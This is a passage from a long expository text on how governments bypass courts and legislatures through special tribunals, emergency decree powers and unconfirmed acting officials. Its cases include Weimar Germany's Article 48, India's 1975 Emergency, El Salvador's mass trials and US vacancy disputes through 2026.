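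In Turkey, the most effective resistance came from the European Court of Human Rights. A State Security Court had sentenced İbrahim Incal, a lawyer and opposition politician, to more than six months in prison for helping to produce a leaflet that criticised the treatment of Kurds in İzmir. In *Incal v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court held by 12 votes to 8 that the trial was unfair. One of the three judges was a serving military officer still subject to army discipline and assessment, so a civilian had good reason to doubt that judge's independence.

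Turkey removed the military judges in June 1999, days before one of these courts sentenced the Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan to death, and abolished the courts in 2004. It was trying to join the European Union, which gave it a strong reason to comply. But criminal courts with special powers took over much of their work. In 2012 one of them convicted more than 300 military officers of plotting a coup, partly on the basis of computer files dated 2003 but made with 2007 software. Parliament had abolished the special-powers courts by the time another court acquitted 236 defendants in 2015.

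### Egypt and El Salvador

Egypt's courts have done little to resist military trials. In October 2014, days after an attack in Sinai killed about 30 soldiers, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi placed "public and vital facilities" under military jurisdiction for two years. The decree covered roads, bridges, railways and power lines, so protesters on a public road could be tried in military courts. Prosecutors also applied it to events that took place before it was issued.

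The Egyptian Coordination for Rights and Freedoms, a group of lawyers, listed 7,420 civilians whom military courts had tried by April 2016. Many were defendants in large group trials. In one of these, the court sentenced a three-year-old boy to life in prison along with 115 other people. The army later said it had meant a 16-year-old with a similar name. Parliament made the military jurisdiction permanent in 2021, and a 2024 law replaced the decree and extended the jurisdiction further.

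El Salvador has kept civilian judges, but its trials of alleged gang members resemble Peru's. President Nayib Bukele's party first forced out many older judges. Since March 2022, his government has made mass arrests under a state of emergency. A July 2023 legal change lets prosecutors group defendants by gang or territory (ABC News, *A mass trial of MS-13 gang members in El Salvador wraps up*, 2026). Officials say more than 92,480 people have been jailed.

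JusticeInfo's *In El Salvador's mass trials, 'the innocent pay for the guilty'* reports that the judges are anonymous and that defendants follow the trial by video from prison. The law no longer provides for a preliminary hearing, at which a judge could have stopped a weak case. An imprisoned gang member, with his face hidden, testifies about the defendants one after another in return for a shorter sentence. Northern Ireland's supergrasses did much the same, but judges there sometimes rejected their evidence. Defence lawyers in El Salvador told JusticeInfo that informants often give no support for their claims and that courts convict anyway. One lawyer had barely a minute with his client, a produce vendor, before the trial. The court sentenced the vendor to 30 years and convicted 163 others with him.

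Pappier (2026), of Human Rights Watch, told a US congressional commission that as many as 1,800 people have reportedly appeared together before one judge, and that some mass hearings last only a few hours. A six-hour hearing for 1,800 people would give the judge 12 seconds for each person.

Courts vary the punishment in gang cases. *143 integrantes de la clica Cinco Cedros Locos Salvatruchos de la MS-13* (Mendoza, 2026), a prosecution press release, reports that 143 people received sentences of 20 to 75 years, depending on their rank and role. But deciding how senior someone was in a gang is different from deciding whether they belonged to it.

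The trials are still growing. Prosecutors made closing arguments in July 2026 against 485 alleged leaders and members of MS-13, one of the two main gangs. The trial of 563 alleged leaders of the other, Barrio 18, opened on 1 December, according to Confirmado's *Comienza en El Salvador un juicio masivo contra 563 pandilleros por homicidios* (2026).

### Testing the security argument

Governments have a serious case for special tribunals, because ordinary courts also lack independence when their judges fear for their lives. Peru's representatives told the UN Human Rights Committee that terrorism had killed more than 25,000 people, that judges had received threats and that the ordinary justice system had released people responsible for attacks.

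Courts can also protect judges without hiding their identities. Italy tried about 475 alleged members of the Sicilian Mafia together in Palermo in 1986 and 1987, in a fortified courtroom built for the purpose. The judges' names were public, and lay jurors sat with them. The trial took 22 months, and the court acquitted 114 defendants, which suggests that a mass trial can separate the guilty from the innocent if the court takes enough time.

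Special tribunals have a mixed record on speed. Peru's military courts were much faster than ordinary ones, mainly because they gave the defence almost no time. Guantánamo's commissions had convicted only about a dozen people by 2025, while ordinary American courts had convicted hundreds in terrorism cases since 2001. In El Salvador, the attorney general reported 10,561 convictions between March 2022 and October 2026 (Díaz Díaz 2026, *Condenados más de 10 mil 500 pandilleros en El Salvador*). That is about one conviction for every nine people jailed, so even mass trials have not kept up with the arrests.

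Special tribunals did convict many guilty people. Peru's retrials confirmed this, but they also showed that ordinary judges could convict the same people, at least once the danger had fallen. The shortcuts mostly harmed innocent people. In El Salvador, Amnesty International believes that thousands of people may have been detained without having committed a crime. Bukele has said that the authorities have released 8,000 innocent people, which shows that they correct some errors but also that the police often arrested the wrong person. FIDH's *International jurists publish report on crimes against humanity in El Salvador* (2026) reports that a group of international jurists has called for an independent commission to review the cases. Peru's experience supports the idea, though a commission that could quash convictions would help innocent people more than one that recommends pardons.

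It is also hard to credit the tribunals with the fall in violence. Deaths from political violence in Peru dropped from nearly 4,000 in 1992 to fewer than 1,700 in 1993, but police detectives had badly damaged Shining Path by capturing Guzmán in September 1992 after months of surveillance. El Salvador had 103 killings per 100,000 people in 2015, according to Newsday. The official rate was below 3 by 2023, a year before the mass trials began, so the trials could not have caused that fall. Mass detention probably explains part of it, and Pappier accepts that Salvadorans feel safer.

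The courts did not always close once the danger had passed. Peru ended its civilian faceless courts in 1997, five years after Guzmán's capture, but military trials for treason continued. Pakistan's terrorism courts closed in 2019 because their legal authority expired and the government lacked the votes to extend it again. Egypt's decree was also temporary, but parliament extended it and then made it permanent in the same week that Sisi lifted the national state of emergency.

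## Rule by decree under emergency powers

Egypt had no sitting parliament in October 2014, so President Sisi could extend the army's jurisdiction over civilians by decree. A government that does have a parliament can often bypass it by declaring an emergency and making law by decree.

### The parts of an emergency power

If a river floods a third of a country, the government may need to requisition boats, close roads and spend money before parliament can pass a bill. About 90 per cent of constitutions contain provisions for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024) by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014.

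An emergency power has six parts:

- The trigger is the event that justifies an emergency. Only 7 per cent of constitutions with emergency provisions listed natural disasters in 1950, compared with 38 per cent in 2017.
- Somebody must declare the emergency. The head of state can do so in 81 per cent of these constitutions, up from 59 per cent in 1950. In 56 per cent, another body has to approve the declaration.
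- The scope is what the government may then decree. About 69 per cent of constitutions allow it to suspend some rights.
- The duration may be fixed or open. By 2017, 36 per cent of constitutions set a time limit that only the legislature could extend, compared with 19 per cent in 1979.
- Somebody, usually the legislature, may be able to end the emergency early. Only 15 per cent of emergency provisions forbid dissolving the legislature in the meantime.
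- Courts may be able to review the declaration, the decrees or both, though judges have often been reluctant to do so while the danger lasts.

Decrees usually come to replace legislation because the legislature cannot or will not end the emergency. Vague conditions for declaring an emergency do limited harm if an opposition majority in the legislature can cancel the decrees a week later. Governments have escaped that check by dissolving the legislature, jailing its members or having a loyal majority in it.

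### Article 48 in Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures when public security and order were in danger. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign them, and the Reichstag, the elected lower house, could cancel them by a simple majority. The article did not expressly mention making laws, and parliament never passed the statute that should have settled the details.

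Weimar governments relied on emergency powers from the start. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923, when Germany faced uprisings and hyperinflation. Parliament also passed six enabling acts, laws that lent its powers to the government. A decree of January 1924 abolished Germany's jury courts, partly to save money, and they were never restored. But President Friedrich Ebert generally used his emergency powers under Article 48 in agreement with parliament.

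In July 1930 the German government first used Article 48, the Weimar constitution's emergency clause, to enact a bill that parliament had rejected. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning wanted to close a budget deficit with tax rises and spending cuts, but the Reichstag rejected his bill on 16 July by 256 votes to 193. President Paul von Hindenburg then issued a modified version by decree. Two days later the Reichstag cancelled the decree by 236 votes to 221, according to the chronology in Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*. Hindenburg immediately dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the measure in another form.

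A separate article of the constitution, Article 25, let the president dissolve the Reichstag. The framers had wanted a president strong enough to balance parliament, a figure the Deutsches Historisches Museum describes as a "substitute emperor". Because the president could also issue decrees under Article 48, the Reichstag risked dissolution if it cancelled one. After a dissolution, the country had up to 60 days to hold an election, and nobody could cancel a reissued decree until the new members met.

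In the election of September 1930, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. This made the threat of another dissolution much more frightening, because another election could have strengthened them further. The Social Democrats had led the vote against the July decree and were still the largest party, but *Die Endphase der Weimarer Republik*, a school worksheet from the Arbeitskreis für Landeskunde/Landesgeschichte, points out that they stopped trying to cancel Brüning's decrees.

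| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency decrees issued | 5 | 44 | 60 |
| Laws the Reichstag passed | 98 | 34 | 5 |
| Days the Reichstag sat | 94 | 41 | 13 |

In Germany, there were twelve decrees for every law by 1932. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* describes ruling by decree as a habit that was hard to break.

The Reichstag had in effect lost its veto, but Hindenburg still had one, because every decree needed his signature. A chancellor without a majority now depended on an 84-year-old former field marshal and his advisers. In May 1932 Brüning tried to cut aid to indebted estates in eastern Germany. Hindenburg, who owned an estate there, said he would sign no more emergency decrees, and Brüning resigned. *Weimarer Republik* (2021), published by Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb), gives this account.

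Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, used the power against another elected government. Prussia contained about two-thirds of Germany's people and territory, and Social Democrats led its caretaker government. On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg removed that government by decree and put Papen in charge of the state. The legal magazine Justice lists the lack of a constitutional court with clear powers of review as one of the constitution's flaws. However, a court for disputes between the national government and the states heard Prussia's complaint. It ruled in October that Papen could run the state temporarily but that the old ministers kept their offices, which left them with their titles but very little power.

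In September the Reichstag met to vote on cancelling Papen's latest economic decree and on bringing down his government. While members were voting, Papen put a dissolution order on the speaker's desk. More than 500 members voted against him, but the government treated the vote as void.

### The Enabling Act of 1933

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire in the Reichstag building four weeks later, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly and let the police hold people without charge. The police arrested thousands of Communists. Hitler's coalition then won a narrow majority in the election of 5 March.

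The Enabling Act departed from the constitution, so it needed a two-thirds majority. The government kept out all the Communist members, and some Social Democrats were in custody or had fled. On 23 March, with Nazi stormtroopers in the building, 444 members voted for the act and all 94 Social Democrats present voted against it.

Article 1, translated in Stanislaus State's *Nazi Enabling Act*, allowed the government to pass laws itself. Article 2 let those laws depart from the constitution, and Article 3 had the chancellor sign them instead of the president. Hitler could therefore legislate without the Reichstag and without Hindenburg's signature, which Brüning had relied on and lost.

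Morsey argues that the Enabling Act gave the Nazis the formal legality they wanted, while the Reichstag Fire Decree, which created a permanent state of emergency, remained the regime's real basic law. The Enabling Act was to expire after four years, and it protected the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, as institutions. The government abolished the Reichsrat in 1934 anyway. A Reichstag of Nazis and their guests extended the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

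### India's Emergency

Unlike Brüning, who ruled by decree because he had no majority, India's prime minister Indira Gandhi had a large one in 1975. But a court in Allahabad had found that she broke election rules and annulled her election to parliament. On 25 June the president proclaimed an emergency at her request, citing "internal disturbance". The cabinet heard about it the next morning. Police arrested opposition leaders overnight, and the authorities cut off the electricity to newspapers in Delhi. They detained more than 100,000 people over the following 21 months.

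India's Parliament approved the emergency and then amended the constitution. One amendment barred courts from reviewing an emergency proclamation, another barred them from reviewing the prime minister's own election, and a third lengthened the lower house's term from five years to six. Several High Courts still held that detainees could challenge unlawful imprisonment. In April 1976 the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one, which left detainees unable to challenge their imprisonment in court while the emergency lasted.

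Gandhi called an election for March 1977, probably expecting to win, and lost. The next parliament rewrote almost every part of the emergency power in 1978. "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a trigger, and the cabinet must now give its advice in writing. Both houses must approve a proclamation by two-thirds of those voting, within a month and again every six months. A simple majority of the lower house can end the emergency, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting to vote on ending it. No Indian government has proclaimed a national emergency since.

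Governments can also rule by decree without a national emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* concludes that presidential orders in India under Prime Minister Narendra Modi have amounted to undeclared rule by decree. It also describes how emergency measures helped Modi's government end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2019. This required a recommendation from the state's assembly. The governor had dissolved the assembly the year before and the state was under central rule, so the national parliament gave the recommendation instead.

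### Closing the legislature in Peru and South Korea

In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori's party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the lower house. Congress still temporarily gave him the power to legislate on the economy and security in 1991, and that November he issued more than 100 decrees. Congress then began to repeal or amend some of them and passed a law to tighten its control over presidential decrees. Fujimori had no lawful way to bypass Congress on this, because the constitution let the president dissolve only the lower house, and only after it had brought down three cabinets.

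On 5 April 1992 Fujimori announced that he was dissolving Congress, and soldiers closed the building. He and his ministers legislated alone for the rest of the year. This was a temporary abolition of the legislature, and it had no constitutional basis. Polls put public approval at around 80 per cent, as many Peruvians blamed Congress and the courts for corruption and for failing to stop Shining Path.

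Foreign governments applied more pressure than Peruvian institutions could. The United States suspended much of its aid, and the Organization of American States pressed for a return to elected government. Fujimori agreed to elect a new single-chamber congress in November 1992, and his supporters won 44 of its 80 seats. In January 1993 the new congress confirmed that his decree-laws would stay in force until it changed them. Fujimori had ruled alone for about nine months and stopped once he had a legislature that would consent.

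On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to silence a hostile legislature by declaring martial law, banning political activity and sending troops to the National Assembly. The attempt failed within hours. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the assembly's members demands it. That night 190 of the 300 members got into the chamber, and all voted to end it. The Israel Democracy Institute credits the crowds outside, the assembly's staff and some hesitation among the security forces. Without them, the members might not have reached the chamber to vote.

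### Renewal in Hungary and El Salvador

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary had a two-thirds majority and could pass almost any law, but decrees were faster and avoided public debate. It declared a "state of danger" over COVID-19 on 11 March 2020, and on 30 March parliament passed a law letting it rule by decree indefinitely. *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing by V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, notes that the same law threatened up to five years in prison for some reporting about the virus.

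Some of the decrees had little to do with public health. In April 2020 the government created a special economic zone around a Samsung factory in Göd, a town with an opposition mayor. This moved the factory's local business tax from the town to the county, which Orbán's Fidesz party controlled.

The first state of danger ended in June 2020, and a second, also over the pandemic, ran from November 2020 to the end of May 2022. Days before it ended, parliament added war in a neighbouring country to the constitution's list of triggers, and the government declared a new state of danger over the war in Ukraine. Parliament extended this one repeatedly. The last extension before the April 2026 election ran to mid-May, which left any further extension to a parliament that Fidesz no longer controlled.

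El Salvador's rules are much stricter on paper. A "state of exception" can last only 30 days, and any extension needs a new decree of the Legislative Assembly. After gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, the assembly declared a state of exception that same weekend, and it has renewed the measure more than 50 times. The assembly was never likely to refuse, because President Bukele's party held two-thirds of the seats in 2022 and won 54 of 60 in the 2024 election, which took place under the state of exception.

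The emergency mainly bypasses the judge, the gatekeeper who would normally examine an arrest. Police usually have 72 hours to bring a suspect before a court, but under the state of exception they have 15 days and need not tell the suspect the reason for the arrest. The fall in killings since 2022 has made the policy very popular. It has also weakened the original reason for the emergency, and the constitution allows an extension only if the circumstances that led to the emergency continue.

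### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a risk of 2 per cent in a year without an emergency, for example, would rise to 3.5 per cent in a year with one.

Lührmann and Rooney described an earlier version of the work in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They matched V-Dem's measure of democracy, which relies on the judgments of more than 3,000 experts, with records of declared emergencies. After controlling for factors such as economic development and inequality, they put the increase at 59 per cent. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on the choice of data and method. It also rests on only 54 episodes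 in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. When such a decline coincided with an emergency, 86 per cent of the democracies collapsed.

These figures do not show how much of the damage came from the emergency itself, because governments do not declare emergencies at random. In *States of Emergency after Domestic Turmoil* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt find that major government crises, riots and revolutions are the most likely triggers. Their earlier *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) found that economic crises make emergencies over political turmoil more likely. Any of these could harm a democracy even if the government issued no decrees. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy also has a motive to declare an emergency, and controlling for income or inequality does not account for such plans.

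The Israel Democracy Institute compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which it chose because their democracies had declined. The comparison can show how emergency powers contributed to the decline, as with the decrees that dismissed officials in Turkey after 2016. The institute accepts that many emergencies pass without harm, but a comparison limited to democracies that had declined cannot show how often this happens.

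Bjørnskov and Voigt also score the written rules of 351 constitutions from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the executive faces no effective limits in an emergency. Half of the score covers how easily a government can declare an emergency, and half covers the powers it gains, such as suspending rights or dissolving parliament. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, while Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. The six items in the index do not include how long an emergency lasts or who can end it, the two factors that mattered most in Weimar Germany and South Korea.

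Written rules do constrain many governments. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13 per cent, unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. But a lawful emergency can still do great harm, as India's did after parliament approved it.

Natural disasters allow a cleaner test, because no government can cause an earthquake to gain power. Across 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, disasters that affected similar numbers of people killed more where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. But the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Powers that a government never used could hardly have caused the extra deaths, so some other difference between the countries may explain them.

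The statistics are strong enough to justify treating an emergency as a warning sign for democracy. The argument that decrees themselves weaken democracy rests more on historical cases like Weimar Germany, where the Reichstag rejected a measure and the government enacted it by decree anyway.

### Emergency statutes in the United States

The US Constitution gives the president no general power to rule by decree in an emergency, so presidents rely on statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, names the statutory powers he or she is invoking and must renew the declaration every year. The Act does not define an emergency. It originally let the two houses of Congress end one by majority vote, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that this kind of vote was unconstitutional. Congress must now pass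 a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses. When President Donald Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall, both houses voted twice to end it, and he vetoed both resolutions.

Trump used emergency statutes far more in his second term. On his first day, 20 January 2025, he declared emergencies over the southern border and energy supplies. He then became the first president to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports to deal with a foreign threat. He imposed them on Canada, Mexico and China over drug trafficking, and in April on most of the world over trade deficits. In July he declared an emergency over Brazil, partly because its courts were trying his ally Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president. In January 2026 he declared emergencies over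 Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and the Senate voted several times in 2025 to end the emergencies declared to impose them. House leaders avoided a vote for most of the year. The 1976 Act requires one after a set number of calendar days, so the House adopted a rule that those days would not count for this purpose. After the rule lapsed in February 2026, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency over Canada, far short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

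The courts were more effective. Several importers sued, including Learning Resources, which makes educational toys. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The dissenting judges replied that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports. The ruling narrowed what a president may do in an emergency. The president can still decide when an emergency exists, because the Court did not rule on whether a long-standing trade deficit is one.

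Trump announced a new worldwide tariff the same day under the Trade Act of 1974. That law caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress agrees to more. By then importers had paid well over $100 billion under the emergency tariffs, and the Supreme Court left refunds to the lower courts.

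## Acting officials and vacancies that avoid confirmation

The president needs the Senate's consent to fill the most senior posts in the federal government. Presidents who expect a refusal, or don't want to wait for an answer, have often put someone in the post temporarily instead, so the Senate never votes on the person doing the job.

The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for "Officers of the United States", although Congress may waive it for less senior ones. Counts of the executive posts that still require confirmation range from 1,000 to 1,200. According to the BL:UF's *Three Cabinet-Level Posts Are Being Run by Officials the Senate Never Confirmed* (2026), an acting official avoids an FBI background check, financial disclosure, a public hearing under oath and a vote.

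The posts include the US attorneys, who run federal prosecutions in the country's 94 judicial districts. A president who wants to prosecute a newspaper editor would first look for a US attorney willing to bring the case. By custom, a nominee goes forward only if both senators from the state return a form called a blue slip, so either senator can block the appointment.

### Recess appointments

The Constitution provides an older way around confirmation by letting the president fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. The appointee can stay until the end of the Senate's next session. The power made sense when senators were away for months at a time, but later presidents also used it for people the Senate would not confirm. In August 2005, George W. Bush made John Bolton ambassador to the United Nations after Democrats had blocked a vote on his nomination. Bush made 171 recess appointments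 in all, and Bill Clinton made 139.

To stop presidents from making appointments during its recesses, the Senate had a senator open a session in a nearly empty chamber every three days and close it within a minute or so, so that it was never formally in recess for long. In January 2012 Barack Obama treated these sessions as a sham and appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers. A soft-drinks bottler that had lost a case before the board challenged the appointments.

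In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices held that the appointments were invalid. Five of them reasoned that the Senate is in session when it says it is, as long as it can do business, and that a break of less than ten days is normally too short for a recess appointment. The other four would have restricted the power much further. The ruling put hundreds of the board's decisions in doubt. It also meant that the Senate could block recess appointments completely by holding very short meetings. Neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden made any recess appointments.

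### The Vacancies Reform Act

Acting officials were already common by then. By 1998 temporary appointees held about 20 per cent of the posts that needed confirmation. The best-known was Bill Lann Lee, whom Clinton wanted as head of the Justice Department's civil rights division. When the Senate would not confirm Lee, the administration made him deputy to the division's acting head, who then resigned so that Lee could take over. Congress responded with the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act is generally the only lawful way for someone to fill a vacant Senate-confirmed post temporarily. It allows three kinds of people to do so:

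- The "first assistant", usually the office's deputy, takes over automatically.
- The president may instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for a different post.
- The president may also choose a senior employee who worked at the same agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

In June 2026 Trump used the second option to put Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, in charge of national intelligence as well. The Senate had confirmed Pulte for the housing job but had never examined his fitness to oversee intelligence agencies.

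An acting official can serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, or about 300 if the post is empty when a new president takes over. An acting official can also serve while a nomination is pending, so a president can gain time by nominating somebody. The nominee usually cannot be the acting official. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court enforced this rule against an acting official whom Obama had nominated for the permanent job.

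When someone fills an office in breach of the Act, the office counts as vacant and only the head of the agency may perform its duties. Anything an unauthorised person does in the office has no legal force, and nobody can approve it afterwards. This penalty covers only duties that the law gives exclusively to that office, and most duties can be delegated. An agency head can therefore hand nearly all of an office's work to someone who never uses the title "acting".

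In 2021 the US patent office had neither a director nor a deputy director, and a senior employee exercised the director's powers. A federal appeals court accepted the arrangement in 2022. Notice & Comment's *Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed* describes a case from another appeals court in which a dissenting judge complained that the majority had left the Federal Vacancies Reform Act a "near dead letter".

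Courts have recently been stricter when one person takes over the whole job. In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Kari Lake, a Trump ally who ran the agency that oversees the broadcaster Voice of America, could not serve as the agency's acting head in name or in practice.

Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also reports breaches of the Act but cannot remove anyone. In August 2020 it found that Chad Wolf and Ken Cuccinelli were unlawfully serving in the top two jobs at the Department of Homeland Security, because the department had not followed the proper order of succession. The department rejected the finding and both men stayed. That November a federal judge in New York ruled that Wolf was not lawfully the acting secretary, and set aside restrictions he had placed on a programme protecting immigrants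 who came to the country as children.

Congress has written a tighter rule for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. When one leaves, the automatic successor is the person who was first assistant the day before the vacancy. The 1998 Act has no such explicit wording, and the disputes of 2025 and 2026 depend on whether it means the same thing.

### Sigal Chattah in Nevada

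A separate law lets the attorney general appoint almost anyone as interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose someone to serve until the Senate confirms a permanent replacement. In the second Trump administration, Attorney General Pam Bondi used this law to appoint Sigal Chattah, a Republican Party official, in Nevada. The state's two senators, both Democrats, opposed her.

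| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | The confirmed US attorney resigns, and First Assistant Sue Fahami automatically takes over |
| 1 April 2025 | Chattah's 120 days as interim US attorney begin |
| 28 July 2025 | Chattah resigns, and Bondi names her first assistant the same day |
| 30 September 2025 | A judge disqualifies Chattah from supervising several prosecutions |
| 11 February 2026 | Trump nominates George Kelesis for the permanent post |
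| 17 August 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upholds the disqualification |
| 8 September 2026 | The government asks the Supreme Court to hear the case |

Chattah resigned two days before her term ended, and wrote in her resignation letter that she looked forward to continuing to lead the office. Resigning before the term ended kept Nevada's judges from choosing a replacement (Sutherland, 2026, *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight*). Bondi asserted in her order that a first assistant could serve as acting US attorney under the 1998 Act. In case that argument failed, she also made Chattah a "special attorney" with power to conduct any legal proceeding that a US attorney could.

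Other prosecutors stayed on in similar ways. As his own deadline approached, Bill Essayli, the interim US attorney in Los Angeles, said on a podcast that "we've got some tricks up our sleeves", according to Roll Call.

Defendants in Nevada argued that Chattah had no authority over their cases. In *USA v. Jackson*, Judge Eric Miller (2026), a Trump appointee writing for a unanimous panel, agreed. He reasoned that the Act automatically promotes whoever is first assistant when the vacancy begins. The Act's time limit also starts then. In Nevada, the vacancy began on 17 January, when Fahami was first assistant. Chattah did not get the title until 192 days later.

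Miller's best argument was that the government's reading would give a department head more freedom than the president. Besides first assistants, the Act allows only confirmed officials and experienced employees to act, and only the president may choose them. Those limits would hardly matter if the attorney general could make any lawyer first assistant after a vacancy, and so make that lawyer the acting official. Miller also pointed out that the government's reading would permit what Clinton did for Lee, which Congress had passed the Act to stop.

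The panel also rejected the special-attorney theory, because giving one person all the powers of the post would create an acting US attorney under another name. It did not decide whether Bondi could have delegated only some of those powers.

### What happened to the prosecutions

The Nevada defendants won little. Ordinary assistant prosecutors had signed their indictments, and the trial judge let the charges stand, holding that those prosecutors' authority came from the attorney general. The Ninth Circuit then put its ruling on hold while the government sought Supreme Court review. *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (Sheehan, 2026) reported on 20 November that Chattah was still in the office.

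Much the same happened in New Jersey. Alina Habba, formerly Trump's personal lawyer, became interim US attorney in March 2025. When her term ran out, the district's judges chose her first assistant as her successor, but Bondi fired the first assistant and gave Habba that job. Trump withdrew Habba's nomination for the permanent post because a nominee could not also serve as acting US attorney. On 1 December 2025, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to decide the question, and it ruled against her. She resigned a week later. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Asks Full Third Circuit to Allow Habba Appointment* (2026) reports that she said she would return if the government won a rehearing. Here too, the trial judge had refused to dismiss the criminal charges.

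Erik Siebert, an interim US attorney in Virginia, left under pressure in September 2025 after his office had reportedly found too little evidence to charge Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. Bondi replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never been a prosecutor. Within three weeks Halligan obtained indictments of Letitia James and the former FBI director James Comey, whose prosecution Trump had publicly demanded, but both cases later collapsed.

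Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Defense of Top Prosecutors Tees Up Debate for Supreme Court*, Currie held that the attorney general gets 120 days in total after a confirmed US attorney leaves, and Siebert had used them up. A 1986 Justice Department memo by Samuel Alito, now a Supreme Court justice, had read the law the same way. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had argued that successive interim appointments were lawful, but that reading would let an attorney general avoid the Senate indefinitely by making a new appointment every four months.

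Currie dismissed the Virginia charges because Halligan alone had presented both cases to the grand jury. The government could seek new indictments, but two grand juries refused to indict James in December, and Currie indicated that the deadline for charging Comey had passed. The government appealed, and Halligan left the post in January 2026.

The New York case also involved James. John Sarcone's interim term in the state's northern district expired on 14 July 2025, and the judges there declined to appoint anyone. The Justice Department demoted the first assistant, gave Sarcone that title, and also made him a special attorney for an "indefinite" period. In August he obtained two subpoenas demanding all documents about the lawsuits James's office had won against Trump and the National Rifle Association.

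In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026), the Second Circuit voted two to one on 21 August to uphold an order cancelling the subpoenas. Only Sarcone's name was on them, so the government could not rely on an assistant's authority. The dissenting judge, Michael Park, thought the rule was simply that a first assistant takes charge of a vacant office until the time limit expires. By the time of the ruling, the grand jury that issued the subpoenas had disbanded. Sarcone was still running the office, although the government accepted that his time as acting US attorney was over.

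An unlawful appointment therefore does little harm to the government's cases when career prosecutors do the work and sign the papers. But the government can lose a case if the appointee acts alone, as Halligan and Sarcone did. Appointees may have to act alone in politically charged cases, because other prosecutors are most likely to refuse those.

### When judges choose the prosecutor

When an interim U.S. attorney's term expires, the law lets judges fill the post. In Stanford Law School's *Who Fills In When Federal Jobs Are Vacant?*, the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell explains that judges used to keep the attorney general's choice in place until the Senate confirmed someone. They sometimes still do, as when Chicago's judges kept Andrew Boutros, whom Bondi had appointed in April 2025. But in several districts judges chose someone else, and the administration fired that person. The Washington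 Examiner's *Tensions and deadlocks over Trump’s US attorney picks hit fever pitch* reports that Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, announced such dismissals on social media.

In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the president could not unilaterally fire a US attorney whom judges had appointed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the government's appeal the same month. Seidel, in *Federal Appeals Panel Considers Who Can Fire Top Federal Prosecutors*, quotes the Justice Department's lawyer arguing that a prosecutor's power is so great that the president must be "the one who can be blamed for it". Some conservatives also find it odd for judges to choose the people who will argue cases before them. That objection has force, but the president could address it most simply by nominating someone the Senate will confirm.

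### The defence of acting officials

O'Connell's research shows that presidents of both parties have relied on temporary officials. Her *Vacant Offices* (2009), which covers the presidencies from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush, found that Senate-confirmed agency posts were empty or filled by acting officials an average of roughly 15 to 25 per cent of the time. Trump stands out mainly for saying that he prefers acting officials. "I like acting," he said in his first term. "It gives me more flexibility."

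In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Duva and colleagues, 2026), the government asks the Supreme Court whether someone who becomes first assistant after a vacancy arises is barred from serving as the acting official. It also asks whether the Act forbids giving such a person all the duties of the office that can be delegated.

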